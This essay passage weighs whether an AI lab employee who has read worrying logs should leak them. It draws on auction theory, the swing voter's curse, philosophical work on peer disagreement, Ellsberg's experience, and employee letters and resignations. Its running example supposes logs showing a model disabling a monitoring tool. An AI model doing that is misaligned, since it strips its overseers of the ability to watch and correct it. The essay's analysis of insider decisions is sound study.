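Economists were studying unequal evidence, mostly in auctions, before philosophers studied the unilateralist's curse. The winner's curse arises in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to every bidder. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its background paper on that year's economics prize, gave mineral rights and financial assets as examples. A leak resembles these items if everyone at the lab wants the same outcome. If some employees also have personal stakes, a leak is closer to what the Academy describes as the usual case in real auctions, where part of the value is common and part differs between bidders.

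Robert Wilson, one of that year's two laureates, had studied auctions with one better-informed bidder in the 1960s. *Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) studied the same case. In a simple example, an oil tract is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 million. One firm knows its exact value, the other firms know only the range, and the highest sealed bid wins.

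An uninformed firm might bid the average value of $50 million. The informed firm would outbid it on every tract worth more than that, so the uninformed firm would win only tracts worth less. Those are worth $25 million on average, for an average loss of $25 million per tract. This winner's curse is harsher than the one equally informed bidders face, and only the uninformed firm suffers from it.

In equilibrium, where no firm can do better by changing its strategy alone, an informed firm that knows the tract is worth h bids the average value of all the tracts worth less than h, which is h/2 in this example. The highest bid from the uninformed firms is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50 million. If an uninformed firm bids $30 million, it beats the informed firm only when the tract is worth less than $60 million. Such tracts are worth $30 million on average, so the uninformed firm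 breaks even. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Webber's working paper, also titled *Competitive Bidding and Proprietary Information*, likewise found that less-informed bidders can expect to earn zero.

The informed firm bids less than the tract is worth in order to make a profit. If its rivals bid low or stay away, it doesn't revise its estimate of the tract's value, because they know nothing about the tract that it does not. An insider who shares her colleagues' goals has no profit to make by holding back, so she has no reason to discount on the facts she can see. This is the strongest support auction theory gives the objection.

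*An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) tested the theory on federal oil and gas leases off the coasts of Louisiana and Texas. Some were "drainage" leases, next to a tract where a firm had already found a deposit. The paper calls a firm that owned an adjacent tract a neighbour. Neighbours had drilling data, while other firms had seismic surveys and could see how much oil the adjacent tracts produced.

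The study covers 114 drainage leases sold between 1959 and 1969. Neighbour firms bid on 95 of them and won 62% of those. They kept about 44% of the leases' value on average, while non-neighbours made roughly nothing. The average firm kept 23% of the value of "wildcat" leases, which were in areas where nobody had drilled and all the firms knew about equally little. Drainage leases were worth more than twice as much as wildcat leases on average and yielded almost four times the profit, yet they attracted fewer bidders. Uninformed firms seem to have understood their disadvantage and bid cautiously.

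In *Bidding behaviour in OCS drainage auctions*, Hendricks and Porter (1993) extended the sample and compared profits by who had bid. The table gives their figures for leases sold from 1959 to 1973, in millions of 1972 dollars.

| Who won the lease | Leases | Average net profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour firm, all wins | 75 | 5.03 |
| Neighbour firm, when no non-neighbour bid | 44 | 4.22 |
| Non-neighbour, when a neighbour also bid | 37 | 1.91 |
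| Non-neighbour, when no neighbour bid | 12 | −1.85 |

Non-neighbours lost money on the leases that neighbours had passed over, but neighbours still made about as much as usual when non-neighbours stayed out. The A + B example has the same asymmetry, since informed opponents change the employee's estimate far more than uninformed ones do.

The averages are imprecise because a few rich tracts dominate them. The loss of 1.85 is about twice its standard error, while the gain of 1.91 is less than one standard error. Hendricks and Porter found stronger evidence in a regression that used firms' bids to predict each lease's profits. Neighbours' decisions accounted for 64% of the variation in profits and non-neighbours' decisions for 15%. Once the neighbours' decisions were known, the non-neighbours' bids added almost nothing to the prediction. On these tracts, at least, the judgments of people without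 the private evidence had almost no bearing on that evidence.

Profits alone don't prove that information was the cause, because neighbours might have valued these leases more for another reason: a firm that controls both sides of an oil pool can manage it better. Hendricks and Porter thought this explanation fitted the data less well. At prices high enough that the government rarely rejected a bid, the highest bids from neighbours and non-neighbours followed roughly the same distribution, as theory predicts when only one bidder is informed.

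The 1988 sample also bears on leaks, where several people hold the same evidence. Of its 114 leases, 74 had more than one neighbour firm, but no more than 17 of those 74 attracted bids from two or more neighbours. If neighbours had competed, they would have bid away most of the profit from their information. Hendricks and Porter concluded that they probably coordinated their bids, which the government did not prohibit, and many may already have had joint ventures to manage production from a shared pool. The informed firms were acting more or less as one. By contrast, twelve employees who have each read the same logs but have not discussed them could each act alone, so the curse can arise among them even though all are insiders.

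### The swing voter's curse

An uninformed voter can also affect the outcome by voting when she should abstain. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains why many people who go to the polls leave part of the ballot blank. In 1994, about a million of the 3.1 million people who voted for governor of Illinois did not vote on a proposed amendment to the state constitution, even though it came first on the ballot.

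In the paper's main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost may be high or low. Everyone wants the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost. The rest know only that there is a 90% chance it is high, and nobody knows how many voters are informed.

Uninformed voters should not all choose the status quo, though that seems the obvious choice. An uninformed voter's vote makes a difference only if the result is otherwise close. If all the other uninformed voters choose the status quo, the result can be close only if informed voters chose the alternative, which they do only when the cost is low. Her vote for the status quo therefore makes a difference only when it is wrong. Always voting for the alternative is no better, because if every uninformed voter did so, each would prefer to switch back.

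Her best choice is to abstain. If all the other uninformed voters abstain too, her vote can change the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, whose correct vote it would cancel. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that an uninformed voter who would otherwise be indifferent between the candidates does strictly better by abstaining, even if voting takes no time or effort. They also showed that large elections of this kind almost always choose the candidate a fully informed electorate would choose.

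A would-be unilateralist who allows for the curse reasons as the decisive voter does, by asking what must be true if her own choice decides the outcome. Unlike the unilateralist, the voter may know nothing, and should then leave the decision to others because they may know something.

This supports the objection in two ways. It gives outsiders a reason to defer to insiders on facts they cannot see. It also means an uninformed person's silence may not reflect any opposition. If an employee without access to the logs says nothing about the launch because she assumes those with access will deal with it, the engineer learns nothing from her silence, even about A.

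The case for deferring depends on shared goals, though. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model also includes partisans, who support one candidate whatever the facts. If one side has more partisans, enough uninformed independents in a large election should vote for the other side, rather than abstain, to cancel the imbalance and let informed independents decide the result. In a lab, colleagues with large shareholdings may resemble partisans for launching. An outsider who knows nothing about an AI model could reasonably press for delay to offset their influence, even if she would defer to informed people without a stake.

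Bostrom and colleagues describe a hydrogen bomb case that raises the same difficulty. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a security elite make policy without public scrutiny. By the swing voter's reasoning, the magazine should have left the decision to the governments, because they were better informed. But it objected that the people making the decision had an interest in secrecy.

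Expertise is also usually a matter of degree. *Aggregating Information by Voting* studies a version of the voting model in which expertise varies continuously, so every voter has some evidence and leans towards one policy. Many voters still ignore their evidence and abstain, because the others are more likely than not to vote for the better policy. An outsider might therefore have a sensible opinion about a lab's AI model and still do well to leave the question to someone who has tested it.

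An insider knows more than outsiders about the logs, but she may know less than a regulator or an experienced reporter about the consequences of acting. If the swing voter's reasoning gives outsiders a good reason to defer to her about the logs, it also gives her a good reason to defer to them about what a leak would do.

Experiments suggest that people can follow this reasoning fairly well. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports the first laboratory study, which varied the number of voters, the share of partisans and the initial odds. Participants behaved as if they knew about the curse and changed their votes to compensate, though only partly and some more than others. Turnout, winning margins and how often the group chose well still closely matched the theory.

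Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, ran laboratory auctions in which one bidder knew more than the others about the item's value. Inexperienced uninformed bidders suffered from a strong winner's curse, and having an insider in the auction did not weaken it much. Only very experienced bidders had largely overcome it, and in their auctions insiders made much larger profits than outsiders, as the theory predicts.

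The difference may be that abstaining is an easy rule to follow, while working out how far to lower a bid is hard. The insider's problem is closer to the bidder's, because she has to decide how much to discount her estimate of A and has no simple rule for doing so.

### Where the comparison fails

The auction models assume that the informed bidder knows everything the others know and more. Hendricks and Porter made this explicit by treating a neighbour's drilling data as a complete substitute for anything other firms could learn from seismic surveys. They thought this was a simplification, but a reasonable one as long as the other firms' own estimates were not very informative. It is much less reasonable for the engineer, because she cannot learn from the logs what a congressional staffer knows about how Congress reacts to leaks. The theory concludes that the informed firm can ignore its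 rivals' doubts, but that firm has no A to estimate, so the conclusion applies only to the engineer's judgment of B.

Everyone at the oil auctions also knew which firms were informed, because ownership of the adjacent tracts was on record. Uninformed firms could therefore bid cautiously on a drainage lease and more freely on a wildcat one. In a lab that restricts projects to cleared staff, employees may not know which of their colleagues have seen a log. The engineer cannot always tell whether someone who disagrees with her is in the second row of the A + B table or the last, and whether she should act depends on which row it is.

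Private information does not help bidders in every kind of auction. *The Insider's Curse* (2011) analyses open auctions in which the price rises in public and the item has both a common value and a personal value to each bidder. With enough bidders, private information about the common value leaves the bidder who has it worse off. This result concerns a bidder's own profit, so it does not directly apply to someone acting for the common good. But it shows that the informed firm's advantage in the oil auctions depended partly on the rules of the sale.

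The most important difference is that bidders learn from profit and loss. The government held eight drainage sales between 1959 and 1969, and firms could compare each bid with the oil the tract later produced, so a firm that regularly overpaid would see it in its accounts. Laboratory participants who bid repeatedly also saw their gains and losses, but what they learned did not always carry over to new conditions. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, found that experienced bidders did well in groups of three or four but bid too aggressively in groups of six or seven and lost money.

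A lab employee usually faces a decision like the engineer's only once, so she has no earlier leaks of her own to learn from. If she does leak, she will never find out what would have happened otherwise. She may not suffer for a mistake either, since a harmful leak mostly hurts other people. She could lose her job over a leak that did a great deal of good, or keep it after an anonymous one that did harm, so what happens to her is a poor guide to whether she judged A correctly.

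## Colleagues who saw the same evidence and did not act

The engineer has better evidence than outsiders because she has read the logs, but eleven colleagues have read them too. In the A + B example, one informed opponent counted for about as much as eleven or twelve uninformed ones. Few lab secrets are known to only one person, and the people who share a secret face the situation that the unilateralist's curse describes, where everyone has equally good evidence and anyone can act alone.

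The risk of a mistaken leak grows with the size of the group. Suppose 1,000 employees can see the same facts, and leaking them would do serious harm, with a value of −3. Each employee estimates that value with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. An employee favours the leak only if she overestimates its value by more than 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 leaks is still about 74%, compared with 1.6% for a group of twelve.

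The correction is also larger with 1,000 employees. If they share the prior from the example with four agents, each should act only on an estimate above about 3.2. If only one employee were able to leak, and she estimated the leak's value at 2.5, she should expect it to be worth 1.25 and go ahead. As one of 1,000, she should hold back, because if the leak were really worth even 1, someone else would almost certainly have an estimate above 3.2 and would leak.

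These figures assume that colleagues' errors are independent. People at one lab hear the same briefings and read the same message threads, so their errors are probably partly shared. If shared sources account for half the variance in those errors, the chance that somebody makes the harmful leak falls from 74% to about 17%. But agreement among colleagues would then be weaker evidence, since they could easily all be wrong together.

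### When informed colleagues disagree

How much weight the engineer should give her colleagues' opinions depends on whether they are her epistemic peers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), this depends on factors such as ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias, and two people can differ on all of them and still be peers if the differences cancel out. Exact equals are rare, but if she can't tell whether she or a colleague is better placed to judge, she has to treat the colleague as a peer, just as someone who can't tell which of two people is heavier has to treat them as weighing the same.

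The encyclopedia also distinguishes two meanings of "peer". A colleague is the engineer's "likelihood peer" if she thinks he is as likely as she is to read a log correctly. He is her "conditional peer" if she thinks they would be equally likely to be right in a disagreement. She may consider him a likelihood peer but not a conditional peer, because she may be sure that if he denied that the model disabled the monitoring tool, he would be wrong.

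According to conciliatory views, a person should move a long way towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic separately work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and roughly as confident in the other's.

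Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this "equal weight view" with an argument about horse races. Two friends watch the same race and regard each other as equally good judges. One is confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. If each could reasonably be 70% sure of being right, then after many such disagreements each could conclude that they were the better judge, without having checked any results. Elga finds this absurd, so he concludes that neither should favour their own judgement. He accepts that, by the same reasoning, 99 peers who have independently reached the opposite conclusion should far outweigh one's own view.

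On this view, the engineer should not go ahead with the leak if her eleven colleagues are her peers, have each considered it independently, and oppose it. This holds even if she read the logs better than they did, because she cannot learn that from the disagreement itself.

The engineer can still discount a colleague's opinion for reasons unrelated to the disagreement. Elga's example is a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. She might discount a colleague who skimmed the logs at midnight, or whose bonus depends on the launch date. But she shouldn't conclude that a colleague is a poor judge just because he thinks the logs are harmless.

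Elga also thinks that people often have no peers among those who disagree with them on contested questions. He imagines two friends at opposite ends of politics, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Questions about AI are connected in the same way. If the engineer thinks AI systems could escape human control, she will believe that a colleague who calls this science fiction has been wrong about many related questions. On Elga's view, she can then give his opinion less weight, and if she thinks he has been wrong often enough, she must even become more confident when he disagrees.

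Elga observes that the people we count as peers on contested questions tend to share our views, which makes the equal weight view much less of a restraint on someone with strong convictions. An employee who consults only her peers may therefore hear little except agreement, from people who make similar errors.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores what the original evidence supports, so two people who both misread the evidence can make their belief reasonable simply by agreeing with each other. On Kelly's "total evidence view", the reasonable response depends on both the original evidence and what peers make of it. If the logs show that the model is dangerous, the engineer is entitled to more confidence than a colleague who misread them.

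This is hard to use as advice, because both of them believe they read the logs correctly. *Persistent disagreement* illustrates the problem with Jack and Jill, two palaeontologists who disagree about the Neanderthals on the same evidence. On an older, less conciliatory version of Kelly's position, Jack can conclude from the disagreement alone that Jill has made a mistake, but Jill can conclude the same about Jack. In a group of twelve, each member could conclude that the other eleven were mistaken. The total evidence view is less permissive, because each additional informed opponent adds to the evidence against a member's view.

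Peter van Inwagen's defence of standing firm comes closest to the insider's objection. He suggested in 1996 that a person may have an insight or special evidence that she can't pass on to others. The engineer might say this about the feel for the model she has gained over weeks of working with it, but she can't say it about logs that her colleagues have read.

Richard Feldman's reply uses two people with equally good eyesight who look out of the same window. One seems to see the dean standing on the lawn, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share the experience itself, yet both should become less confident. The engineer's colleagues may likewise have an impression that the model is harmless. She needs a reason, beyond the fact that it is hers, to think her impression is better than theirs.

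Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view relies on a more modest kind of private evidence, which she calls "personal information". A person usually knows that she isn't drunk, exhausted or joking, but can't be as sure about anyone else. If she has very strong grounds for a belief, this difference can make it reasonable to suspect that something is wrong with a peer who denies it. If a colleague insisted that the logs never mention the monitoring tool, the engineer could reasonably guess that he had opened the wrong file. It would be much harder to believe that eleven people had all made a mistake like that. The argument also wouldn't help her much in judging the consequences of a leak, because nobody at the lab has very strong grounds for confidence about those.

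These positions differ a great deal on how to respond to one person who disagrees, and much less on how to respond to eleven. They also mostly concern belief, where a person can suspend judgement. According to the encyclopedia, action has no such middle option, because someone who suspends judgement about whether to act has in practice not acted. If her colleagues' disagreement leaves the engineer at fifty-fifty, she does not act and the launch goes ahead.

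### What silence proves

None of the engineer's colleagues has told her that a leak would be wrong. They have not taken the matter further, but people who agree with her might not either.

The earlier example of 15 scientists deciding whether to publish offers a way to put numbers on this. Suppose each employee forms a favourable or unfavourable view of the leak, which is right 75% of the time, and the leak is as likely beforehand to be good as bad. The engineer's view is favourable, so on her own evidence the chance that the leak is good is 75%. Let q be the chance that a colleague who also favoured the leak would actually carry it out. If the leak is good, a colleague stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75q, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − 0.25q. Each silence therefore multiplies the odds that the leak is bad by

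(1 − 0.25q) / (1 − 0.75q).

| Chance that a colleague in favour would leak (q) | Effect of each silence on the odds against | Chance that the leak is good, after eleven silences |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 3 | Below 0.01% |
| 50% | × 1.4 | 7% |
| 10% | × 1.05 | 63% |
| 2% | × 1.01 | 73% |

The silence of eleven colleagues would be decisive evidence against leaking if colleagues always acted on their views, but almost no evidence if only one in fifty did. An open objection from one colleague multiplies the odds against the leak by 3, whatever the value of q, the probability that a colleague acts on their views. When q is 10%, that objection is stronger evidence than eleven silences.

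A large number of silent colleagues can make up for a small q, provided they judge independently. With 999 silent colleagues and a q of 2%, the odds against the leak being good rise about 24,000-fold. But if only one supporter in a thousand would act, the odds rise by a factor of 1.6, and the engineer should still think there is a 65% chance that the leak is good.

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, thought q was tiny among American officials. In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, he estimated that "dozens, perhaps hundreds" of them knew the government was concealing a disastrous policy as it escalated the Vietnam War in 1964 and 1965, and that as many knew the same before the invasion of Iraq. Many were distraught, some objected to their superiors, and a few resigned without attracting much notice. None took documents to Congress in time to prevent either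 war. Ellsberg counted himself among those who should have done so in 1964.

Daniel Ellsberg told Kingsbury (2023), in *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*, that whistleblowers' colleagues often "know the same things" and also consider them wrong, but "keep their mouths shut". He said this was true of many of his own colleagues who opposed the Vietnam War.

Ellsberg's colleagues had reason to stay quiet, since an official who talked could lose his clearance, job and pension. Ellsberg thought loyalty mattered at least as much. Officials are proud to be trusted with secrets, and the promise to keep them becomes part of who they are. In *Secrecy & Whistleblowing*, he described the rule against publicly challenging powerful men's policies as "the sacred code of the insider". When his friend Tony Russo asked whether he knew of anyone with access to the study, Ellsberg said no, although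 he had a copy in his own safe. After his trial ended in 1973, nearly all his former colleagues avoided being in the same room as him for at least fifteen years.

He thought situations grave enough to justify a disclosure on the scale of the Pentagon Papers arose every couple of years, yet he counted only two such disclosures in four decades. If dozens of people knew about each situation and agreed that the public should know, the chance that each of them would speak was well below 1%.

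Ellsberg was not a neutral witness. Colleagues who agreed with him about the facts, and even that the war was wrong, could still have expected worse consequences from leaking secret documents than he did. He also wrote that none of the dissenters of either period seemed to have considered going to Congress with documents. If so, their silence is not evidence for or against doing it.

Similar pressures exist at AI labs. According to Engadget, the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to drop agreements that restrict staff from speaking out, promise not to retaliate, set up anonymous reporting and allow open criticism. Employees may also hold shares that would lose value if a launch failed. The staff who described their fears to Axios in November 2026 disagreed about what to do, and they spoke only anonymously.

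But the engineer can ask her colleagues why they stayed silent instead of guessing. They have already read the logs, so she can do this without disclosing anything. Their answers may not be entirely frank, but she would probably learn more from even a few than from the silence of eleven colleagues.

### The letter that more than a thousand signed

On 28 July 2026 many lab employees did speak out together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. An early copy listed 1,171 signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on his blog a few days later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists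 of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Only thirteen people had signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. The difference doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, because the evidence and the risk of signing had both changed. Gold (2026) notes in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that *Pacing the Frontier* came out the week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the new letter, and an employee who publicly agrees with her chief executive risks much less than one who accuses him of hiding something.

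Most staff still didn't sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the names with LinkedIn headcounts and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's, or about 4% overall. The other 96% were not necessarily opposed. Many may never have seen the letter before it came out, and Mowshowitz thinks its organisers concentrated on senior people.

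A signature is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Mowshowitz praises the wording because people who supported preparing to slow AI development, but not slowing it yet, could sign without committing to a particular view of the danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects comments showing how much the signatories differed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

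John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An employee who thought she was alone in worrying about the pace of progress could see from the list of signatories that she wasn't, and revise her guess about what her silent colleagues believed.

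The letter gives her much less help with a leak. Sawyer's comment shows that a person can share a worry but doubt the proposed remedy. The signatories also asked for coordination because they thought no company or country could easily slow down alone. They made their opinion public but kept the evidence behind it private, so the letter did not make that evidence any easier to check.

### Who gets a vote

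Bostrom and colleagues concede that a vote among the people with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have forbidden a leak that many people now admire. But they only presume that most of those people opposed a leak, and Ellsberg's account gives some reason to doubt that.

If many of Ellsberg's colleagues agreed with him but were too frightened or too loyal to act, a secret ballot might have had a different result than their behaviour suggests. A vote among everyone with clearance would also have counted anyone who had never read the papers, and Ellsberg wrote that reading them in 1969 cured him of wanting to be one of "the President's men". A commenter under *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* pointed out that most of the people who kept the papers secret had been involved in what the papers revealed.

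Bostrom and colleagues suggest widening the vote beyond the people able to act. If two of three people who could carry out an act favour it while almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed, it seems morally wrong to count only the three. The people able to act may also be unrepresentative, since those who thought the act a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. At a lab the distortion could run the other way, because people who object to its work may leave and lose their access. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open, and note that the voters are at least easy to identify if only those able to act can vote.

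Outsiders can't see the evidence before they vote. The HIV experts faced the same problem, and the suggestion in that case was to imagine how people would vote if they knew the evidence.

Elga's account of advisers who lack some of one's evidence makes that idea more precise. He imagines a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5% because she doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. As a formula,

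P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X),

where H is the claim in question, P′ is the adviser's set of probabilities and X is the evidence that she lacks. For the engineer, X is the contents of the logs. She should ask how outsiders would vote if they had read them, which leaves the facts to her but takes outsiders' values and their knowledge of governments and the press into account.

She still has to guess the result of the imagined vote, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem, but they expect even inaccurate guesses to reduce the curse somewhat, as long as the most optimistic people realise that they are unusually optimistic. That is hard for someone who has just read an alarming log, because the outsiders she imagines reading it will probably be alarmed too.

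Ellsberg could see how a small group of outsiders responded to the evidence well before the public had it. He gave the Pentagon Papers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1969 and to newspapers only in 1971.

### Whether lone acts usually do good

*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* makes the more basic objection that history favours people who acted alone. It lists Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, along with Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The 2013 version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper even raised the possibility that, under their principle, Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The post argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general rule against it would discourage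 them further. It recommends arguing about the specific harms of an act instead.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle in the past might not have made things better, though they suspect that people remember the successes of lone actors more readily than the failures. They also argue that the curse could have done good overall and still be a real bias. If people in the past deferred to authority too much, the curse may have pushed the number of unilateral acts closer to the right level. By the same reasoning, where people are already strongly inhibited from acting alone, adding their principle would make matters worse.

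The curse model can show how much inhibition would be too much. In this example, twelve people have read the same logs, and their estimates have the usual normally distributed errors. Fear stops a fixed share of those who favour a leak from leaking, whatever their estimates. The last row of the table replaces fear with the best shared threshold for twelve people, using the same prior as before.

| What the twelve do | Harmful leak happens (V* = −1) | Beneficial leak happens (V* = +1) |
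|---|---|---|
| Everyone in favour is willing to act | 87% | Almost 100% |
| One in ten of those in favour is willing | 17% | 65% |
| One in fifty is willing | 4% | 18% |
| Anyone with an estimate above 1.6 acts | 5% | 98% |

When only one supporter in fifty would act, the curse almost disappears, but the group also misses more than four in five of the good leaks. If they all adopted the principle of conformity too, they would prevent few more mistakes and lose most of the remaining good leaks. If Ellsberg was right about officials, this was roughly their situation. The threshold prevents about as many harmful leaks as fear does but hardly any good ones, because it stops people according to how strong their case is, while fear stops a well-founded leak as readily as a mistaken one.

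Some commenters under the post replied that new technology makes past experience a poor guide. If one inventor had kept the machine gun to himself, another would have built it a little later, but some future inventions might do damage that nobody can undo. Another commenter answered that people in every age could have said the same. A leak can also be irreversible, since nobody can make a published document secret again. One commenter proposed "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own views but combine many views before an important action.

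Fear may not stop supporters at random, a possibility the twelve-person example leaves out. If people weigh the personal consequences of a leak against the good they think it would do, only those with very high estimates of that good will leak, and fear will work much like the threshold. In that case, the people who leak have already applied something like the discount, and applying it again would make them too cautious. But they would also be the people with the highest estimates in the building, as expected under the curse, and if a shared error or a personal bias had inflated those estimates, neither the fear nor the threshold would correct it.

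## Who joins a lab, who leaves and who speaks out

The twelve people who have read the engineer's logs all applied to the lab, got through the interviews and have not yet resigned, and anyone who leaks will also be more willing to act than the rest. Each of those four stages can produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people one observes differ systematically from those one does not. This is the first part of the reply to the insider's objection, because a person considering a drastic step may have been selected for unusual views, and her estimate may be too high even though her evidence is good.

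### Who applies and who gets hired

People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to apply to a frontier lab than people who think it is overhyped, and people who think the labs do harm have a reason to stay away. Applicants as a group therefore probably tend to overestimate the speed of AI progress and the good that labs do. It is harder to guess whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger, since some people join because they fear the technology and want to make it safer.

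The evidence on who joins a lab is indirect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values) trace their decision to enter the field to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. Until quite recently, most academics considered the field "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. So the early recruits held a view that most of their profession rejected, and many had taken it from the same writer. But most lab employees do not work on alignment, and the engineers who build products may have read none of Yudkowsky's work.

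Self-selection also skews any vote on a launch. Bostrom and colleagues' worry about people who never acquired the means to act applies to researchers who turned the labs down because they thought frontier AI was too dangerous to build. The engineer's colleagues, who favor the launch, all thought the lab's work was worth joining, so she has some reason to trust their reassurance less. But she joined too and may share any other mistakes the group makes.

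Hiring can make staff more alike. Anthropic puts candidates through a "culture interview", which now includes a question about the company's stock, according to the website The State of AI. Two former employees told Axios the question was new, though co-founder Daniela Amodei has said the company has always had some form of culture interview. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has wondered aloud whether newer recruits are joining for the right reasons. Turning away people who mainly want the money should make the staff more willing to speak against their own financial interest, but it should also narrow their range of outlooks.

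### Who stays

Some of the people who worry most leave. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" in a post that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

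Worry alone does not determine who leaves a lab, because some worried employees stay. Fortune (2026) reported that two Anthropic employees publicly supported some of Coxon's claims and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, agreed that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction.

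Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree more about what an individual can do about the danger than about the danger itself. Coxon announced his resignation in a thread that the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reproduced at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but felt they had to build the technology themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He was more hopeful that the labs could agree to slow down. By contrast, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said that he stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risks, and that he would leave otherwise.

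In the A + B example, whether people resign depends mainly on their views on A, the consequences of acting. Those who leave think outside pressure will do more good than working inside, and those who stay think the opposite. An engineer who believes her leak would lead governments to act therefore disagrees with her remaining colleagues about A, the part of the judgment where the logs are least useful to her.

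### Who speaks

Labs also influence which employees the public hears from. Mowshowitz argues that interviews about extinction tend to feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from discussing it. He thinks they do this mostly through cultural pressure, and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic.

Even on a letter as safe to sign as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous in a copy from the day it came out. Anthropic, the company that has most often presented itself as cautious, employed nearly half of all signatories (533), compared with 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

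The stages have opposing effects, but these don't necessarily cancel out. The invented figures below start with 10,000 qualified researchers, a quarter of whom are very worried about AI. Very worried people are less likely to join a lab and more likely to leave it, but they are far more likely to speak publicly at some point.

| Stage | Unworried | Moderately worried | Very worried | Share very worried |
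|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified researchers | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 25% |
| Join a lab | 200 | 500 | 150 | 18% |
| Still there three years later | 180 | 400 | 75 | 11% |
| Have spoken publicly, whether or not they stayed | 2 | 15 | 45 | 73% |

In this example, the staff are less worried than the profession, while the current and former employees who speak publicly are much more worried. An outsider would be badly wrong to judge the staff by those who speak, or to take the others' silence as a sign that competent researchers see no problem. The real proportions are unknown, and finding them would require surveying a representative sample of people at each stage.

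### What the surveys cover

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed the profession as a whole. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. The latest round went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. The Czech website SMARTmania reports that 1,489 researchers answered the question about the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Their mean estimate was 18% and their median 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces figures showing that a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or lower and another quarter at 25% or higher.

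About a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied, so this sample also has a selection effect, and nobody knows its direction. The answers also predate the break-ins and resignations of 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals took part. Their median estimate of the probability of outcomes as bad as human extinction was about 5%, but the wording of such questions affects the answers, so comparing the two rounds is a poor way to tell whether researchers changed their minds.

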